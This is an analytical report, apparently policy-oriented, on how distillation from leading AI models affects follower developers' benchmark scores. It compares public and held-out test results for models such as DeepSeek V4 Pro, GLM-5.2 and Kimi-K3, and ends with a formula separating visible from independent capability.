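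Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge a model acquired in pre-training, and that a follower would do better to build a stronger base model. But their figures may exaggerate both results. The researchers suspect that conversational training data does not match the format of the benchmarks, which would lower the broad students' scores without any loss of knowledge. Some of the narrow students' gain may also come from learning to answer in the few words that the scoring requires. The students also had weak base models by later standards, and they learned from ordinary chat answers without long reasoning traces.

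### What reasoning traces changed

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its reasoning traces visible, along with six smaller models distilled from it. To make the smaller models, DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on 800,000 samples, without applying reinforcement learning to them. The table gives DeepSeek's results for the distilled Qwen models on AIME, MATH-500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology).

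| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
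| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the previous year, on both mathematics tests. On GPQA, a four-option science test, it scored 33.8 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing, and both closed models scored far higher. A ranking based on mathematics alone would have put the student above models that did much better on science questions.

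DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, but that model scored 25.6 points lower on AIME and 7.1 points lower on GPQA than the distilled model of the same size. Distillation took less compute as well.

A student may need few traces. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that 920 examples from R1, including past AIME problems, raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model from 16.8 to 61.2 per cent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 72.6 per cent after training on 800,000 samples, so the 920 examples produced about four-fifths of the improvement, if the two sets of results are comparable. Because 920 worked solutions are too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, the base model must already have contained most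 of the mathematics. The traces taught it to use what it had, for example by checking its steps and trying another approach.

Other experiments support this interpretation. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained some Qwen3 base models only on science reasoning traces that ended in correct answers, and others only on traces that ended in wrong ones. Both groups improved by similar amounts, including on mathematics, which was not in the training data. This suggests that the students mainly learned how to work through problems. However, the main traces came from a small model related to the students, so the study is weaker evidence about what a much stronger teacher could add.

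Guha and colleagues got better results from the same approach by using better data. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.2 million examples to produce OpenThinker3-7B, which averaged 55.3 per cent on 12 tests, against 42.9 for DeepSeek's student of the same size. Some of this lead depends on how they ran the tests. They measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2 per cent on GPQA, whereas DeepSeek had reported 49.1. OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.7, which is 20.5 points above their figure for DeepSeek's student but only 4.6 above DeepSeek's own.

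The strongest model, R1, was not the best teacher. It outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, by eight points on GPQA and 23 on another science test, but students trained on QwQ-32B's outputs scored about two points higher on average. A student trained on the outputs of a third model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, could solve almost no programming problems. One possible reason is that some reasoning traces are too unlike what the student would write. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) selected, from several of R1's solutions to each problem, the one to which the student assigned the highest probability. Training on these solutions raised the student's scores by four points on average. A follower therefore does not always need the leader's newest model, and losing access to that model may set the follower back less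 than the difference in scores suggests.

### Students outside their training domain

A benchmark gap is more informative if skills learned in one field carry over to others. *OpenThoughts* provides a fairly clean test because it trained each student on questions from a single field and then tested it on all three fields. The table shows average scores for students each trained on about 31,600 of R1's answers. The first row comes from the original model's published scores.

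| Training data | Programming tests | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| Mathematics | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 |
| Science | 9.0 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

Traces from any of the three fields raised scores in both mathematics and science. Students trained without science questions still made most of the improvement in science, which again suggests that students pick up a general way of working through a problem. Some of that improvement may be superficial, because the original model did no better than guessing on GPQA and may have gained points merely by learning to finish with an answer in the expected form. Only students trained on programming improved at it, and the others got worse.

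Other studies disagree about how well these gains carry over. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained only on mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting). *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, by contrast, reports that a student trained on 920 traces scored 60.0 per cent on GPQA, against 48.4 to 57.7 for three models of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers note that one of those three was trained only on problems with whole-number answers, which may have lowered its score.

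The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement. On GPQA, as in competition mathematics, a model benefits from working through hard problems at length. The study that found forgetting also tested conversation and instruction-following, where long reasoning helps less and training narrowly on mathematics can do harm. The variety of the training data matters too. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) warns that small, hand-picked sets of traces may not prepare a student for other fields, and found that hard questions requiring several reasoning strategies transferred the most.

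These tests all use fairly short problems with known answers, and most are public. They show that skills gained through distillation can transfer from one kind of test to another. They are weaker evidence about whether those skills transfer to long projects or to benchmarks whose questions developers have never seen.

### How much computing power distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can stay competitive. It estimates that distillation could make such developers several times more efficient. If it made them three times as efficient, for example, a follower could reach a given level with a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. A leader with ten times the follower's computing power would still be ahead by a factor of about 3.3.

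The estimate draws on several imperfect comparisons. R1's students did as well on GPQA as one would expect from models with several times more pre-training, and as well on MATH as one would expect from models with at least hundreds of times more. Because the reduction in training clearly depends on the test, Epoch AI also looked at broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats six-fold as an upper bound on the reduction from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

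These comparisons count different things (pre-training, tokens and parameters), and Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. OpenAI can also use its own models' full output probabilities, which a rival cannot. A note in Epoch AI's essay suggests that the models distilled from R1 were trained on full probabilities too, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on samples. That makes these models better evidence of what a rival can achieve with query access, provided it can obtain the reasoning traces.

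Epoch AI concludes that distillation narrows a ten-fold gap in computing power but probably does not close it, and gives four reasons. First, small models cannot absorb everything a large one can do, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Second, distilled models may do unusually well on particular benchmarks and less well elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for example, are often weak at recalling facts. Third, leading developers can withhold their best models. Fourth, reasoning across many kinds of task still seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower has to do itself.

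Nobody has directly measured how much distillation saves in building a frontier model. CNAS explains that doing so would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It infers that distillation must be valuable because competitive companies would not otherwise invest in it. That inference is reasonable, but a technique can be worth its price even if it accounts for only a small part of a model's ability.

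### Nathan Lambert's assessment

Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged". He argued in Interconnects that a little of the leader's data can bring massive gains when a developer enters a field without a training process of its own, but much smaller ones where it already has good data and methods. He knows the technique first-hand, partly from Olmo 3, whose developers relied heavily on text from other models, so he also has an interest in defending it.

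After Kimi-K3 came out, Lambert returned to the subject in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He disputed the technology analyst Ben Thompson's claims that distillation now happened during reinforcement learning and was becoming more important. He thinks grading with a rival's model gives limited improvement, because graders are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use at the scale of reinforcement learning. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, but the 150,000 exchanges it reported are few compared with the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's training.

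Lambert thinks distillation matters most at the start of post-training, when supervised fine-tuning gives a model its first examples of how to reason in a new field. He mentions CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead, as a case where a follower could benefit. The distilled dataset might contain about a million prompts. The follower then has to generate and filter more data of its own and run extensive reinforcement learning before its model approaches the level of GLM-5.2 or Kimi-K3. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, distillation accounts for a smaller share of final performance.

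Lambert also says that the fine-tuning data would be very hard to use without the teacher's reasoning traces, which followers get by circumventing the API's restrictions. The gains in mathematics from training on GPT-5.2-chat's text suggest that ordinary answers can be more useful than Lambert implies, at least for a small student with unused ability. The traces are probably more important for a follower near the frontier, because it has already drawn out most of what its base model can do.

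### What depends on the student

Style transfers most easily, followed by the habit of working through problems at length. The follower's model can learn both from a modest number of examples. Skill at a specific type of task also transfers well if the follower queries the rival's model on that task. Common benchmarks tend to reward these abilities, so distillation can raise a follower's scores quickly.

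Knowledge transfers less easily. R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored about 10 points lower than its 32-billion-parameter student on MATH-500 and 28 points lower on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge. The gap on AIME was 44 points, so size also limits how well a student can reason about hard problems. A follower at the frontier has a large model, so this limit affects it less, but its student still needs the facts that pre-training provides.

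Reinforcement learning also depends on the base model. Early in R1's development, DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its own 671-billion-parameter base model using only reinforcement learning, the AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, higher than any distilled student's. DeepSeek acknowledges that this base model's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so even R1-Zero may have learned something from a rival indirectly.

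Whether a student model can overtake its teacher depends on what its developer does after imitation. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites research finding that a teacher's ability limits what a student can learn from it, and that students can also overfit to the teacher's flaws. Lambert counters that students sometimes surpass their teachers. He believes that Anthropic distilled a version of its mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, from the larger Claude Opus, and that Sonnet was for a time the better of the two. These claims are compatible because, although a student that only copies its teacher has little chance of surpassing it, a developer with a strong base model can use the copied behaviour as a starting point and improve on it with its own reinforcement learning.

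## Whether distilled models do worse on tests they could not prepare for

In a memorandum signed on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). He wrote that the resulting models fall short of the originals but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost" (quoted in Lebovic, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, 2026).

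If Kratsios is right, a distilled model should fall further behind on a test its developer could not prepare for. A follower that queries the leader's model mainly on skills tested by well-known benchmarks will mostly teach its own model those skills. The 2023 imitation study found something similar on a small scale. A held-out benchmark, whose questions the evaluator keeps private, should show whether the follower's ability extends beyond those skills.

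### The excess drop

Suppose the leader's model scores 90 per cent on a well-known test and 70 on a held-out one, while the follower's model scores 88 and 50. Both do worse on the held-out test, perhaps because it is harder. Kratsios's claim implies that the follower's score should fall by more than the leader's:

excess drop = (F_known − F_new) − (L_known − L_new)

Here F is the follower's score and L is the leader's. The follower drops 38 points and the leader 20, so the excess drop is 18 points. Statisticians call this a difference of differences. Subtracting the 2-point gap on the known test from the 20-point gap on the new one gives the same result.

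An excess drop can also appear when the follower is weaker at everything. Suppose the leader's odds of solving any question are three times the follower's. On an easy test, the leader solves 95 per cent (odds of 19 to 1) and the follower 86 per cent (19 to 3). On a hard test, the leader solves 60 per cent (3 to 2) and the follower 33 per cent (1 to 2). The gap grows from nine points to 27, again an excess drop of 18, even though the leader's odds are three times the follower's on both tests.

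A fairer comparison is between the follower and a model that scores the same on known tests, provided those tests are hard enough to separate good models. If the two are equally capable, they should also score the same on the new test.

Another weakness of the evidence is that outsiders don't know how much any Chinese developer distilled. The models discussed below come from companies that American officials, American developers or commentators suspect of distilling. Several leading Chinese developers deny it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

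### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI committed to its own suite before seeing any results. It found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so the change of tests added about six months to the lag.

Two of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were held out. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI used the "semi-private" set, which a few third parties may have seen. The table gives percentage scores, with the held-out tests at the bottom. CAISI estimated V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, from a subset of the questions. CAISI gives no ARC-AGI-2 result for GPT-5.4 mini.

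| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
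| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |

Opus 4.6 is a good comparison for V4 because the two score almost the same on the six public tests, averaging 87.2 and 87.8 per cent respectively. On the two held-out tests, Opus 4.6 averages 61.5 per cent and V4 averages 45, so V4 drops about 17 points more. Four of the public tests are so easy for these models that they could hide a difference between them. If only the other two, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, are compared with the held-out tests, V4 still drops 15 points more than Opus 4.6.

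CAISI's overall ability scores are 999 for Opus 4.6 and 800 for V4, which means Opus 4.6 has roughly three times the odds of solving a task. This difference barely showed on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

So far this supports Kratsios, but V4 also trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public benchmark. DeepSeek could have prepared for it, but apparently either did not or had little success. CAISI (2025) had found a similar pattern in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and slightly ahead on SMT 2025. On Cybench, an established set of hacking tasks, it scored 40.0 per cent against GPT-5's 73.5. These models are weaker on some kinds of work whether or not the questions are secret.

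The other complication is that GPT-5.4 mini scores much like V4. It is within a point of V4 on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, level with it on CTF-Archive-Diamond and three points behind on PortBench. OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini, so its profile can't be a sign of copying by a foreign rival. Epoch AI believes OpenAI distils its mini models from larger ones, so the profile may still be typical of distilled models, authorised or not. It may equally be typical of any model that is cheaper and less capable than the leaders.

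The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini is also relevant to the phrase "at a fraction of the cost". CAISI found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53 per cent less than the mini model's to 41 per cent more. V4's price advantage over models of similar ability is therefore modest.

### GLM-5.2 and the fall from SWE-Bench to PortBench

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI disputed this in July 2026 because GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6. Test secrecy doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because CAISI also measured a gap on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models fix real faults in software projects. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1.

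CAISI's two evaluations together cover seven models on both software tests, which makes it possible to compare how far each one falls.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
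| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 33.6 |

GLM-5.2's excess drop depends on which American model you choose as the leader. It is 30.6 points against GPT-5.5, about five times the standard error implied by CAISI's figures, but 7.2 points against Opus 4.8, which is close to one standard error and could easily be chance.

Opus 4.8 has an excess drop of 23.4 points relative to GPT-5.5. Anthropic is the supposed victim of distillation, so something other than distillation must be able to cause a drop this large. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic gained eight points on SWE-Bench Verified and less than one on PortBench. Anthropic may have concentrated on the kind of work that SWE-Bench contains, or PortBench may suit OpenAI's models. The table shows that the two Chinese models are weak on PortBench, but not that this type of drop is unique to them.

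CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had published no results on cyber benchmarks. If GLM-5.2's strength came mostly from imitating advertised skills, you would expect it to lag further behind in cybersecurity than overall, but its cyber lag was shorter.

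### Kimi-K3's cyber results

At launch, Kimi-K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding comparison, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported much weaker performance in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

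The institutes gave Kimi-K3 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw. Kimi-K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Kimi-K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

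The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. On average, Kimi-K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi-K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The average step reached doesn't measure the share of the work completed, because later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out.

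The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the contrast between Kimi-K3's general and cyber scores. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a rival distilling from Claude would collect many answers about programming and few about exploits. The institutes tested the American models with those filters off, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers can hardly access.

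This is plausible, but comparing Kimi-K3 with the leading models makes its weakness look more unusual than it is. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that in April 2026, three months before Kimi-K3, two American models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had recorded. UK AISI puts the usual lag of open-weight models in cyber at four to seven months, so a typical open-weight model in July would have been level with American models from before those jumps.

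Opus 4.8 is a better comparison, because it scores almost the same as Kimi-K3 on Epoch AI's general index. In CAISI's earlier ExploitBench run, Opus 4.8 was 17 points ahead of GLM-5.2, and in the joint run Kimi-K3 was eight points ahead of GLM-5.2. This puts Kimi-K3 about nine points behind Opus 4.8, compared with 44 behind the leaders. The estimate is rough, because the set-ups seem to have differed slightly and GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the joint run. Kimi-K3 seems weaker at exploits than its general scores suggest, but by much less than the headline figures imply.

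GLM-5.2's results also count against The Decoder's explanation. If Z.ai distilled from Claude, it would have run into similar filters, yet GLM-5.2's lag in cybersecurity was shorter than its general lag.

### Stricter tests of computer use and threat detection

Evaluators can also make an existing test harder. OSWorld measures whether a model can operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 305 longer tasks that involve rarer applications, several applications at once or unfamiliar versions of Linux. Eight closed models completed between 59.0 and 77.7 per cent of the tasks, and six open-weight models completed between 10.2 and 55.1 per cent. Kimi-K3 completed 39.3 per cent.

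Calculating an excess drop also requires scores on the original test, which Wang and colleagues give for only one model on each side. Claude Opus 5 fell from 83.4 to 75.7 per cent, and MiniMax M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, fell from 75.2 to 28.9 per cent. MiniMax M3 therefore fell by 38.6 points more, an excess drop larger than any in CAISI's results.

Much of this comes from the length of the tasks. Most OSWorld tasks have a single subgoal, while OSWorld-Pro tasks have nine on average, and a model must complete each one before starting the next. A model with a 97 per cent chance of completing each subgoal will finish all nine in 76 per cent of tasks (0.97⁹), while a model with an 87 per cent chance will finish only 29 per cent. These results are almost exactly the scores of Opus 5 and MiniMax M3, so a ten-point difference per subgoal is enough to produce a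 47-point gap.

Task length doesn't explain the whole gap. On this simple model, MiniMax M3 fails at a subgoal more than four times as often as Opus 5, whereas on OSWorld it failed at a task only about 1.5 times as often. Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations, neither of which involves distillation. They trace many of the failures to poor clicking. Only 39 per cent of MiniMax M3's clicks and 42 per cent of Kimi-K3's moved the task forward, compared with at least 83 per cent for every closed model. Open-weight models also did worst on unfamiliar versions of Linux, which Wang and colleagues suspect developers rarely train on because there is little money in it.

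A comparison of security agents found almost the opposite. In CTI-REALM, a public benchmark from March 2026, a model reads a report about a cyberattack, searches computer logs for traces of it and writes a rule to detect it. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open-weight and seven closed models on the same 50 tasks. Under the benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages per task, Kimi-K3 scored highest, at 0.69. Its lead of 0.01 over GPT-5.6 Sol was well within the margin of error.

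Garg and colleagues also raised the limit to 300 messages. A model that runs out of messages scores zero for the whole task, even if it has completed parts of it. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out on 12 of the 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 under the higher limit. The top five scores were then 0.74 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3-flash, 0.72 for Kimi-K3, 0.71 for xAI's Grok 4.6, 0.70 for Z.ai's larger GLM-5.3 and 0.69 for Opus 5. Garg and colleagues treat the leading models as tied because another run of GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70.

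This study includes the closed models needed for a comparison, but it can't show whether a model does worse on unfamiliar material because it changes the message limit, not the questions. It does show that some Chinese models match the best American ones on a long professional task, and that an evaluator's settings can hide this.

### Objections to the held-out results

Outsiders can't check a private test, so they have to trust that PortBench's tasks are fair and that CAISI, an agency of the American government, ran them properly. CAISI made its results easier to trust by fixing its suite in advance, reproducing DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own results on some public tests, and using Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5 to 10 per cent lower. V4 also scores far below Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, which a separate organisation wrote.

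Private tests may also be slightly less private for the leaders. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but queried the American ones through cloud services, so the questions passed through systems outside its control. There is no sign that anyone trained on the questions, but if anyone did, the leaders' scores on the private tests would be inflated.

Test settings can also put some models at a disadvantage, as the message limit in CTI-REALM did. Limits on text are especially likely to hold back Kimi-K3, which wrote about 126,000 tokens per task in OSWorld-Pro, compared with 23,000 for Opus 5. UK AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it didn't adjust its set-up to suit them. But when it raised the limit on its shorter cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the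 same American models as before. No similar check is available for Kimi-K3's network attacks or V4's PortBench result.

American developers choose favourable tests too. The excess drop subtracts the leader's own fall to allow for this, but that works only if both sides prepared for the same tests to a similar degree. The contrast between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 suggests that this is often not the case. Testing both sides on a suite that neither chose is a better remedy.

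Even independent comparisons can disagree widely. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. But Tom's Hardware reports that when Artificial Analysis revised its index, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks it added.

The most direct challenge to Kratsios comes from Lebovic's private set of ten hacking scenarios. They are based on flaws that he and his colleagues discovered, including one that let them take over accounts at a large American bank. Lebovic found that Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better on them than Opus 4.6, the model that Z.ai allegedly distilled to make it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, also allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, regularly beat it too.

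Lebovic used only ten scenarios and accepts that they cover only part of what a model can do. He also found that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.1, so the American lead had not disappeared. But the flaws were not public, so it is hard to see how Z.ai could have trained for them. If the allegation is true, GLM 5.1 is a counterexample to the idea that a distilled model is always a weaker copy.

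It contradicts only part of the memorandum. GLM 5.1's successor, GLM-5.2, still scored 18 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, so a follower can overtake its supposed teacher in one field and remain well behind in another. Lebovic's results also show how quickly such weaknesses can disappear. Alibaba's large Qwen 3.5 model did badly on his scenarios despite good public scores, but Qwen 3.6 Plus, one generation later, did well.

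The memorandum is right that the benchmarks Chinese developers publish have tended to overstate their models' abilities. V4 and GLM-5.2 both did worse on PortBench than their developers' claims suggested. The evidence that distillation caused this is much weaker, because GPT-5.4 mini fell short by just as much, and Opus 4.8 by nearly as much.

### Four causes of a drop

At least four things could make a follower's score fall on a held-out test.

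Distillation can cause **contamination**, the presence of test questions in the training data. A follower that collects prompts from the internet may unknowingly send public test questions to the leader's model and then train on the answers.

A developer can **tune a model to known tests** without leaked questions by training it on similar problems, teaching it the expected answer format, and keeping whichever version scores best. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* (2026) that Kimi-K3 has some brittleness that "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", slang for tuning a model to benchmarks at the expense of its wider ability. He works for a competitor and offers this as an impression.

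In **narrow distillation**, the follower learns only some of the leader's skills, because it didn't ask about the others or the leader's model refused to answer. The follower's scores on tests of the skills it learned are accurate, because it does have those skills.

Different priorities among developers can produce the same profile without any copying. For example, a developer that sells coding assistants may spend little on training its models for hacking or for obscure versions of Linux.

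The table shows what each cause would do to a follower's scores on three kinds of new test.

| Cause | New questions of the same type and difficulty | A new type of task in the same field | A field in which the leader's model refuses to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Score falls | Score falls | No special weakness |
| Tuning to known tests | Little change | Score falls | No special weakness |
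| Narrow distillation | Little change | Score falls if the follower never asked about such tasks | Weak |
| Different priorities | Little change | Score falls if the developer neglected such tasks | Weak only if the developer neglected the field |

A held-out test can therefore identify contamination if the new questions closely match the old ones in type and difficulty. PortBench can't do this for SWE-Bench Verified, because translating a program is a different task from repairing one. ARC-AGI-2 comes closer because it also has public puzzles in the same format, but CAISI published results only for the semi-private set. None of the comparisons above can show whether the Chinese models had seen the public test questions.

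The other three causes are much harder to separate, because each leaves a model good at some tasks and worse at others. A distinctive sign of narrow distillation would be that the follower is weak at the tasks the leader refuses to do. Kimi-K3 partly fits this pattern. It equals the best American models at writing rules that detect attacks, but never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. However, Kimi-K3 would have the same profile if Moonshot had simply taken no interest in offensive hacking. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what Moonshot asked Claude and what else it trained Kimi-K3 on, which test scores don't show.

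How to correct a benchmark gap depends on why the follower does worse on new tests. If the cause is contamination or tuning, the public score overstates even the skill the test is supposed to measure, and a fresh version of the same test would give a more accurate figure. If the cause is narrow distillation or different priorities, the public score is accurate but covers too little, so evaluators need to test more fields.

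## Whether a small gap shows what the follower could do alone

Suppose evaluators corrected a benchmark gap for all these problems, so that it measured exactly how much better the leader's model is today. Someone worried about cyberattacks could rely on that figure, because a copied skill works as well as one developed independently, and the leader can't remove it by closing the follower's accounts.

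A small benchmark gap can accurately reflect a follower's present capability, meaning what its model can do now, but be misleading about its independent capability, meaning what it could have reached by now without the leader's answers. The gap is therefore much less useful for judging what the follower could build without access to the leader's model.

What a follower could do without the leader depends on which kinds of help are removed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the term "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. A developer a few months behind can distil, but it can also adopt methods the leader has already shown to work, buy training tasks that have since become cheaper, and hear about new ideas through blog posts or gossip. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a source suggests that DeepSeek would probably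 be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT. No policy could undo that influence, but governments and developers can act on the narrower question of what would happen if the follower lost only its query access.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how far present and independent capability can diverge:

F = I + s(T − I)

Here F is the score of the follower's model, I is the score it would have reached alone, and T is the score of the leader's model when the follower queried it. Distillation closes a share s of the gap between I and T. If s is 0, the follower learned nothing from the leader, and if s is 1, it matched the leader's model.

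The following numbers are invented, though they resemble ECI scores from 2026. The leader's best model scores 160, and the leader has been gaining 14 points a year. The follower collected its answers six months ago, when the leader's best model scored 153, and has been training since then. Alone it would have reached 145, and s is 0.7. Its model therefore scores

F = 145 + 0.7 × (153 − 145) = 150.6

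The visible gap is 9.4 points, or about eight months at the leader's pace. The independent gap, between the leader and what the follower could have done alone, is 15 points, or about 13 months. The visible gap therefore understates the leader's lead in independent capability by about five months.

Another developer might reach 150.6 through its own research, without querying a rival's model. Its visible gap would be the same, but its independent gap would be eight months.

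DeepSeek's experiments with R1 give a rough idea of what s might be. On AIME, R1 scored 32.8 points higher than a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Distillation closed 25.6 points of that gap, or 78%, so s was 0.78. On GPQA, the same calculation gives 0.43. These were small models with full access to the teacher's reasoning traces, so the figures may not apply to a frontier model. Still, the table shows how much the choice of s matters when the score stays the same.

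| Share transferred, s | Score alone, I | Actual score, F | Visible gap in months | Independent gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150.6 | 150.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.43 | 148.8 | 150.6 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.70 | 145.0 | 150.6 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| 0.78 | 142.1 | 150.6 | 8.1 | 15.4 |

Even an analyst who knew s and T would struggle to estimate I, because the calculation magnifies errors in F. Solving the formula for I gives I = (F − sT) / (1 − s). If s is 0.7, each point of error in F becomes 3.3 points of error in I. The 90 per cent interval for Kimi-K3's ECI is five points wide, so the interval for I would be almost 17 points wide, equivalent to more than 14 months of progress.

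The formula treats capability as a single number, although a follower might copy the leader's coding ability and develop its mathematical ability independently. It also doesn't account for a follower that builds on what it copied and overtakes the leader.

### The attribution problem

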